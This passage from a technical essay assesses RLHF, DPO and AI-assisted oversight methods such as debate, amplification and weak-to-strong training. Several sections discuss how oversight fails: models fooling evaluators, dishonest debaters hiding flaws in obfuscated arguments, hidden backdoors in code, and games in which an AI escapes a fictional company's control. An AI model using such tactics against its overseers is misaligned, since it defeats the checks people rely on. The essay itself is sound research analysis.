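where *x* is now ordinary pretraining text and γ sets how much it counts. While the model learned to please the labellers, it also kept practising the prediction of text. This reduced the losses on every test without making labellers like the answers less, and it took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Some loss remained on DROP, on SQuAD and in translation. Customers who wanted a helpful assistant would hardly have noticed, but one who wanted only a translator had a small reason to prefer the unaligned model.

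InstructGPT was trained mainly to be helpful, and the unaligned model used for comparison should have that training too, so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is a better test of the alignment tax. Recent measurements on reasoning models are less encouraging. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One version of the examples contained long reasoning, and the other contained a short fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal.

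| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on refusals with worked reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on immediate refusals made the model almost perfectly safe by this measure but erased all the gains from reasoning training. The safety training took about ten minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance. Another model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, lost only one point on a science test after training on worked reasoning, but it still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, down from 50.7%. The same training lowered the accuracy of a third model, LIMO, by eight points and made it very slightly more harmful.

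These figures show that careless safety training can badly damage a model's reasoning, even when the training is quick. They don't measure RLHF, because Huang and colleagues trained the model purely by imitation. Their method was also crude, with five passes over a thousand examples and nothing to protect the model's reasoning. The measure of harm is rough too, since one question that the paper treats as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

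*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition the claim that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. Newer work gives reason to doubt that this loss is inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several approaches that sacrifice less performance, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest of the model to refuse.

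Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to remove the tax altogether. They train on safety and reasoning tasks at the same time, which gives two gradients, each a list of changes that would improve one of the two abilities. If the safety gradient *g*ₛ points partly against the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ, they remove the conflicting part:

new *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ, whenever *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative.

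Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). The −3 would undo some reasoning ability, so the method keeps only (0, 4). A small enough safety update then doesn't harm reasoning. In the reported experiments, safety improved with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

If other researchers confirm it, this is a strong result for competitiveness, though again not for RLHF itself, because a language model rather than a person grades the safety of the answers. The guarantee covers only abilities that appear in the reasoning tasks. The method also shortens the safety gradient, from 5 to 4 in this example, so some of the alignment tax may return as slower progress on safety. Sun and colleagues try to limit this by choosing reasoning tasks that conflict with the safety gradient as little as possible.

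The evidence suggests that preference training need not use much computation or reduce a model's abilities much, if developers do it carefully. Human judgements are the cost most likely to grow, because harder tasks take longer to judge.

### Running without understanding, and judging without it

Nobody has to understand a model to train it with RLHF, and the reward model can be just as opaque as the language model. RLHF would easily meet the third requirement if that meant only that the procedure still runs when humans don't understand the model.

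But the signal also has to stay correct, and RLHF's signal is correct only where the judge can evaluate the output. A labeller asked to compare two physicists' arguments for a particle accelerator may understand neither and will still pick one. The loss is computed the same way whether or not that choice was informed. Random choices carry no information and do little harm, but if labellers pick whichever argument looks more professional, the reward model learns to reward a professional appearance.

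RLHF doesn't require people to understand a model's reasoning as long as they can easily judge the results. People can tell whether a holiday plan suits them without knowing how a network produced it. Whether RLHF can cover enough of what developers want from advanced AI depends on how often judging the result of a task is easier than doing the task.

The DeepMind group relied in 2018 on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and Leike has since defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning. Customers can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies can assess their employees' work in a fraction of the time it took to do. Most computer scientists also believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

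Leike's most relevant example is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, might take more than 1,000 hours to write, while its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and he takes this as a sign that the reviews are informative, though noisy.

They probably do, but the figure is less impressive than it looks. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both would reject most papers. People can also agree and still be wrong. For example, the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could all have agreed about an invented statistic.

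Leike lists exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else's is forged. Work meant to deceive the judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick would approve the code. And if reviewers won't run a program because it might be dangerous, writing a new one may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

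The mathematical analogy also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It is easy to check that a proposed timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. But confirming that no timetable could work may require ruling out every candidate, and no short check is known in general. The claim that a complicated plan is safe is often of this second kind, since it means that nothing in the plan will cause a disaster. A judge can verify a flaw that someone points out far more easily than the absence of flaws, which is one reason to give judges an AI assistant that looks for flaws.

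Leike replies to those who reject the principle outright that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This is persuasive about research by people who mostly want to be right. But RLHF rewards a model only for approval, over many thousands of attempts, and no human author faces quite that pressure. Leike accepts that models will at some point learn to fool their evaluators, and claims only that the principle will hold for long enough to be useful.

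Even when judging work is easier than doing it, judging may take too long. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. If judging just one output per prompt took 12 hours, as it does for a conference paper, one full-time reviewer would need 396,000 hours, or about 200 years. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and comparing that many pairs of papers would still take one reviewer 24 years. Newer reward models may need less data, and a company can hire many reviewers at once, but few people are qualified to review the hardest work. A developer will be tempted to have them spend three minutes on each output instead of 12 hours.

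## Direct preference optimization against the three requirements

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF and depends on the same human judgements, so it has most of the same limits. It is simpler and cheaper to run because it has no reward model to fit, but it usually learns from a fixed set of answers, which causes some additional failures.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, written here for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*:

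π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

The normalizing term *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. There are too many possible answers to compute this sum, so a developer can't calculate the best model directly from this formula.

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the model:

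*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

*Z*(*x*) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) cancels. Leaving out *x* for brevity, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

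DPO puts this probability into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Gradient descent on this loss updates the language model itself. The quantity β log(π/π₀) serves as the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the log-ratio log(π/π₀) to +2 for the chosen answer and lowered it to −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The log-ratios differ by 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. The implied probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer is therefore σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the implied probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

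The size of the next update is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong order, here 0.38. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

In theory, DPO loses nothing by skipping the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and language model can express the same set of rewards. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, and the two methods produce different results.

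### Cost and quality

RLHF has to keep generating and scoring new answers, whereas DPO needs only the comparisons, the model in training and a fixed copy of the starting model. For a chat model such as InstructGPT, this saves little computation, because reinforcement learning was already a tiny share of the total. The saving is larger for agents, because one attempt at a task may involve a long series of searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers chose DPO to avoid that expense. They had the model attempt each task several times, used another language model to score the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. This gave them about 21,000 pairs, which they could reuse without running the agent again.

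DPO should also take a smaller share of training compute as models grow. The compute for a pass over a fixed set of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, while pretraining a larger model usually also takes more text, so its compute grows faster. This meets Christiano's criterion for competitiveness, but only while the same comparisons remain useful.

The evidence on quality has become less favourable to DPO since the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared several versions of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a checker to score maths answers and a reward model to score chat answers. Offline DPO trained on pairs of answers written by the starting model. Online DPO made new pairs from the current model's answers at every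 step, while semi-online DPO used answers from a copy of the model that was updated only every few steps. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and scores each against the group's average.

| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) | Chat score (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
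| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in maths, but only about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, so offline DPO's weakness comes from training on old answers rather than from the DPO loss. The experiment tested only one fairly small model, and GPT-4o rather than people judged the chat answers.

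Old answers may not be the only problem. Zhang (2026) found in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO came from the separate preference model that usually labels the new pairs. That model is fitted to the comparisons, so it can't contain more information than they do. Swamy and colleagues suggest that it still helps because judging answers is simpler to learn than writing them. For example, a reward model might quickly learn that good summaries mention the main event, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a model whose summaries score well. Offline DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the same examples. Swamy and colleagues tested several rival explanations on summarization and found more evidence against each of them than against their own, though they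 couldn't rule the others out completely.

Developers often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the most capable models almost always came from training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Companies publish little about their newest models, so the evidence since then comes mainly from open ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and Olmo 3 used the same order. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that received 140 offline DPO updates of 128 pairs each before reinforcement learning. OpenAI also offers DPO to customers who want to adapt its models, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used this service on GPT-4.1 mini.

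*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reverses the order, using reinforcement learning for reasoning and then DPO for conversation and tool use. The DPO stage raised AlpacaEval scores by 12.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 33.5 for the 70-billion one. Longer answers may explain some of the larger gain, because offline DPO nearly doubled the 70-billion model's average answer length, from 253 tokens to 495, and automated judges often favour long answers.

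### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO can be overoptimized even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found for RLHF. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. When β let the 6.9-billion-parameter model move far from its starting point, quality usually peaked after a quarter of the data and then fell, so even one pass through the data was usually too long.

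Part of the cause is that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios widens, however wide it already is. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, but the data contains just one person's choice of A. A perfect optimizer would then drive the probability of B to zero, whatever the value of β. A variant called IPO aims for a fixed gap instead and penalizes the model for overshooting it, and it overoptimized less in these experiments.

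The comparisons also provide no information about answers that nobody compared. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability, one person prefers A and another prefers B. DPO's loss is as low as it can be when the model gives each of them 50%. It is equally low when the model gives each of them 0.1% and puts the other 99.8% on a third answer, C, which nobody has seen. In reinforcement learning, the model would produce C at some point and the reward model would score it, though perhaps wrongly. Offline DPO never samples C, so it cannot penalize it.

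The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it, which is good news for scalability. But a developer would have trouble knowing when to stop training. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was closely related to the quality of the model's summaries, so somebody still has to judge the new outputs. Researchers were still proposing remedies for overoptimization in February 2026, when *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) appeared.

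### Chosen answers that become less likely

DPO can also make a model less likely to give the answers people chose. In the worked pair, the log-ratios were +2 and −3. If they were −2 and −7, the difference would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.47, but the chosen answer would be only about a seventh as probable as before training. The probability it lost would have gone to answers outside the pair.

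*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The researchers gave models a statement, asked whether the models agreed, and used DPO to train them to prefer one word to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

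A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, the first of which tracks agreement. "Yes" is (3, 1), "No" is (−3, 1) and "Never" is (−4, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of their difference, (1, 1). Multiplying each word's numbers by this direction and adding gives the change in its score, which is +4 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −4 for "Never". "No" has gained two points on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained six on "No". This happens because "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share.

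This matters for safety because two refusals can also be very similar. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the drop by removing the pairs of answers whose internal representations in the model were most similar, which worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

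Displacement is common but often harmless. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test data. Displacement does no harm if the probability moves to another good answer, and in the summarization experiments quality at first improved as the likelihood of the chosen answers fell. Filtering seems a reasonable remedy for the harmful cases, provided someone looks for them, since a falling loss does not reveal them.

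### Comparisons that a model outgrows

Each comparison in a fixed dataset records which of two old answers was better. A model that already writes better answers than either seems to gain little from learning to prefer one of them over the other.

*Olmo 3* shows that this argument is too simple. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had reached the point where imitating worked answers from Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size, made it worse. The team then paired those answers with ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the stronger model's answers. Its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 66.2% to 70.7%, and its score on a logic puzzle test rose from 70.5% to 74.5%. A model can therefore still learn from the difference between good and bad answers when imitating the good ones no longer helps.

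But the method assumes that whatever distinguishes the stronger model's answers is an improvement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users who were wrong more than doubled after DPO. Later reinforcement learning did not remove it. Pairs made by the strong-and-weak method produced more of this behaviour than pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The comparisons looked neutral, but the model learned an unwanted trait from them along with the wanted ones. Old comparisons can remain useful for longer than one might expect, but a developer who makes them automatically still has to check what the model learns from them.

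### Online variants

Online DPO deals with old answers by replacing them during training:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them, or a checker marks them right or wrong.
3. The developer's software pairs a good answer with a bad one.
4. The model takes a DPO step on these pairs, and the process repeats.

The model now has to produce its own mistakes so that training can correct them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) illustrates why this helps in the narrow task of choosing audio settings. With a weak penalty for diverging from the starting model, the model trained with offline DPO often broke the required output format. The model trained with GRPO kept to the format because GRPO penalized each malformed output as soon as the model wrote it.

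The answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Semi-online DPO can generate a large batch of answers in parallel and train on it for ten steps or so before updating the copy of the model that writes them. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, updating that copy every 100 steps was enough for maths but made training on chat requests unstable.

Going online brings back most of what DPO was meant to remove. The developer has to generate answers throughout training and usually needs a reward model to judge them. People could judge them instead, but the chat experiments lasted 1,500 steps, so refreshing every ten steps would have required 150 rounds of labelling. Using a reward model also brings back overoptimization. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher, and they had to correct for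 length when choosing which version to keep.

Online training also teaches a model only about answers it happens to write, a limit that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes in its survey of these methods. If a model never attempts a certain kind of sabotage during training, online DPO can't directly discourage it. Online DPO is in effect another way to do the reinforcement learning in RLHF. It avoids the problem of training on old answers, but it is no more scalable than the judge that scores the new ones.

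### What the missing reward model could have shown

Errors in human judgement affect DPO as much as RLHF. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) expect these errors to get worse as models surpass people, whichever method a developer uses.

But DPO also removes the separate reward model, which a developer could test. A developer can give a reward model two answers that differ only in how confident they sound. If it scores the confident one higher, the developer can change the data and retrain it before any language model learns the bias. If a finished language model flatters its users, the developer can also check whether the reward model scores flattery higher or the fault arose elsewhere.

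A DPO model still has an implicit reward, which anyone with the trained model and its starting version can calculate for any answer. This reward can also serve as a separate judge. *V-STaR* (2024) used DPO to train a verifier to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and it picked out good solutions better than a conventional verifier did. But the implicit reward exists only after the model has been trained on the comparisons, so it can't provide an early warning. Its accuracy also hardly tracked quality in the summarization experiments, so high accuracy wouldn't be very reassuring.

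Losing the reward model matters less for oversight than it first seems. A reward model is a large network that nobody fully understands, and testing its scores on known cases doesn't show how it will score strange new ones. A developer who uses DPO can also fit a reward model to the same comparisons to look for biases, with few extra resources. This check would be imperfect, because the language model may learn something different from the same data, but it would still catch a bias that is obvious in the comparisons.

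An alignment scheme can work without humans understanding the model even if it has no reward model that people can inspect, and a reward model trained on mistaken judgements would still give the wrong signal if people could inspect it. On current evidence, the stronger reason to keep a separate reward model is that it tends to produce a better language model.

| Test question | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
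| **Scalability:** does the scheme survive a far better optimizer? | No: true quality peaks and then falls as training moves further from the starting model. | No: with a loose constraint, quality usually peaked after a quarter of the data. |
| **Competitiveness:** does its share of total cost shrink? | Mostly: InstructGPT's training added less than 2% to GPT-3's computation, but harder work takes people longer to judge. | Mostly: it needs no reward model or sampling, but offline training brought only a quarter of the online gain on AlpacaEval. |
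| **Opacity tolerance:** does its signal stay correct when no human can follow the reasoning? | Only if people can judge the result: in one reading task, they approved 65% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41%. | Only if people can judge the result: the loss uses the same human choices and has no means of correcting them. |

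## Overseers assisted by AI

RLHF and DPO both give the wrong signal once people can't tell good work from bad. One possible fix is scalable oversight, which keeps the training method but gives the overseer AI help to judge work it could not judge alone. The overseer still scores the model's output, and training still favours whatever scores highly.

### Help from earlier models

The DeepMind group's 2018 paper proposed a scheme of this kind, which Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling:

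1. Developers train an agent by ordinary reward modelling, on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. This agent helps people judge a new agent's work on a harder task. It might summarize the work, check facts or solve a small problem that people hand to it.
3. The assisted judgements train the new agent, which then helps people judge the next one.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating thousands of novels would take people too long, so one helper summarizes the plot, another checks the grammar, and another describes how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it.

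The scheme relies on evaluation being easier than production at every level, and on the helpers covering everything that matters. If no helper checks whether a novel copies existing books, training may well produce an agent that plagiarizes. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers questions instead of judging answers. To answer a hard question, the person passes smaller questions to several copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to give the person's final answer directly, and copies of this new model help with the next round.

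Suppose the first model can imitate an hour of a person's work, and each person may consult ten copies of the latest model. The second model imitates a person working with ten copies of the first, or 11 hours of work. The third imitates 111 hours, and the next 1,111. Each training example still takes an hour of human work and ten calls to a model.

This growth depends on people being able to divide the questions and on each model imitating perfectly. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether difficult thinking can be divided this way. If each round of imitation lost 5% of the accuracy, about 60% would remain after ten rounds. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate or whether agents trained to look for mistakes could reduce them.

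### Feedback from written principles

AI systems can also replace most of the human judgements. Anthropic did this in 2022 with a method it called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, for example that answers should be honest and should not help anyone commit a crime. A model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The trained model then writes pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the answer in each pair that better follows a principle. Developers train a reward model on those choices and then proceed as in RLHF.

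Having an AI judge answers against a set of principles makes judgements very cheap, and people need to understand only the principles. But applying a principle takes knowledge. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug, the judge can't identify the one that avoids harm without knowledge of which dose is dangerous. The judge is often similar to the model it judges, so it may well have the same gaps in knowledge. The reward model is also still a proxy, and training can over-optimise for it.

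*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* attributes models' skill at tasks such as writing partly to human feedback and AI self-critique, and notes that people can judge writing fairly reliably. AI feedback works best on such tasks, where it produces judgements at low cost that people could have made themselves.

### What a judge could decide under ideal play

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which one won. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to a point the judge can check.

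*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the code and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function, the second disputes one library call, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

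Chess shows how much debate can help a judge. Suppose one debater claims White can force checkmate within ten moves, five by each side. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 590 trillion ways to play those ten moves, far too many for a person to examine. In a debate, one debater plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force checkmate, a perfect player will always do so as White.

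Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require, gives an exact measure of the gain from debate. If the judge is a computer that can make only quick checks, one adviser lets it settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if it hears two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and almost all theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

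The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's quick checks are correct. Real debaters can miss the best reply, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and human judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio edition of their post, they had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought amplification might have the same limit.

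For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can't say which claim is false.

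If an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, an honest debater who challenges a step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. A judge who accepts any argument that survives the challenge will therefore nearly always accept this flawed one. The judge could avoid this by rejecting every long argument, but that would also rule out correct ones, which the judge may be unable to tell from flawed ones.

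Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out every detail in a form that people can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. If its length grew with the cube of the computation, a 1,000-step computation would take a billion steps to write out. Debaters therefore have to split the argument and examine only part of it, which lets a dishonest debater hide the flaw.

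### The prover–estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
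3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns more the larger the estimator's error, but only if she correctly says whether the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false claim into four parts, of which one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being true and all four together no chance. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about 6 points, and at the level after that to less than 2. She therefore earns very little from a tactic that would have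 won the original kind of debate.

The paper proves that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect at least a certain reward, whatever the estimator does. It also proves that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps her average reward close to a limit set by how often her answers are right, and that this estimator needs only moderately more computation than she does. If training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes, the prover therefore answers almost every question correctly.

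Many arguments are not "suitable." The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim in her argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that majority holds even if a few turn out to be flawed. A proof in which every step has to be right is much less stable. Stability is measured by ρ, the largest factor by which the argument can multiply an error in its parts, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for an argument split *d* times.

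A proof with a million steps takes about 20 successive halvings, and each can double the error. That gives a guaranteed reward of 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth of the maximum for a round. The estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the precision it needs, so a meaningful guarantee would take an enormous amount of computation. The computation also grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split, which is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten.

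The protocol deals with the judge's dilemma by rejecting fragile arguments even when they are true. This is sensible for safety, but a developer can't use the protocol on a question for which only a fragile argument exists. The theorem also needed repair because an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, according to the July 2026 version.

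### Experiments with weaker judges

Most tests of debate give the debaters a text that the judge can't see. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories in front of human judges who hadn't read the stories. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

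Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task, but they did clearly better than judges working alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

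These results are encouraging, but the judges mostly lacked information rather than intelligence. A debater can supply information by quoting the story, and the software in the story experiments marked which quotations were genuine. It is much less clear how a debater could help a judge who is unable to follow an argument.

### How success changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to use the difference in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees to predict how often oversight will work. They measured general ability by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A model 400 points behind another should win about one vote in 11.

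They had many pairs of models play four games, with one model as overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They then fitted lines relating each model's skill in a game to its general ability, and used those lines to estimate how often the overseer would succeed.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
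| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. More hopefully, on TruthfulQA, one of the datasets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

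The estimates already allow for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If the final system is 1,000 points ahead of the first overseer, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, the result depends heavily on whether the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able.

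| Steps | Overseer has a 700-point advantage at equal ability | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 76% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 63% | Almost 0 |

Six steps are best when the overseer has the advantage, because each step then has a 96% chance of success. Without that advantage, further steps only add chances to fail. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern, which is more useful than the particular percentages. Developers should look for oversight methods that favour the overseer, and shouldn't expect a longer chain to make up for a method that doesn't.

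The percentages are rough. The models were playing villains in simple games as instructed, whereas a misaligned system would have its own reasons to deceive. Chatbot Arena votes are an imperfect measure of intelligence. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue and that failures at different steps are independent.

### Leaving the judge weak

In weak-to-strong generalization, by contrast, developers train a strong model on labels from a weak one and hope it does better than its teacher. It might, because pretraining has already taught the strong model a great deal, so even poor labels may be enough to show it which task to do. But the strong model may also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, as the human simulator does.

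The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a result of 81%, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7.

OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns introduced this measure in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, with an extra term in the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. GPT-4 then performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Ordinary training on the weak labels also produced models better than their teachers, but much of the gap remained.

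Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this research themselves, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents' best method reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

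That method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple way of scoring, but the agents had probably still found something that suited their particular models and data.

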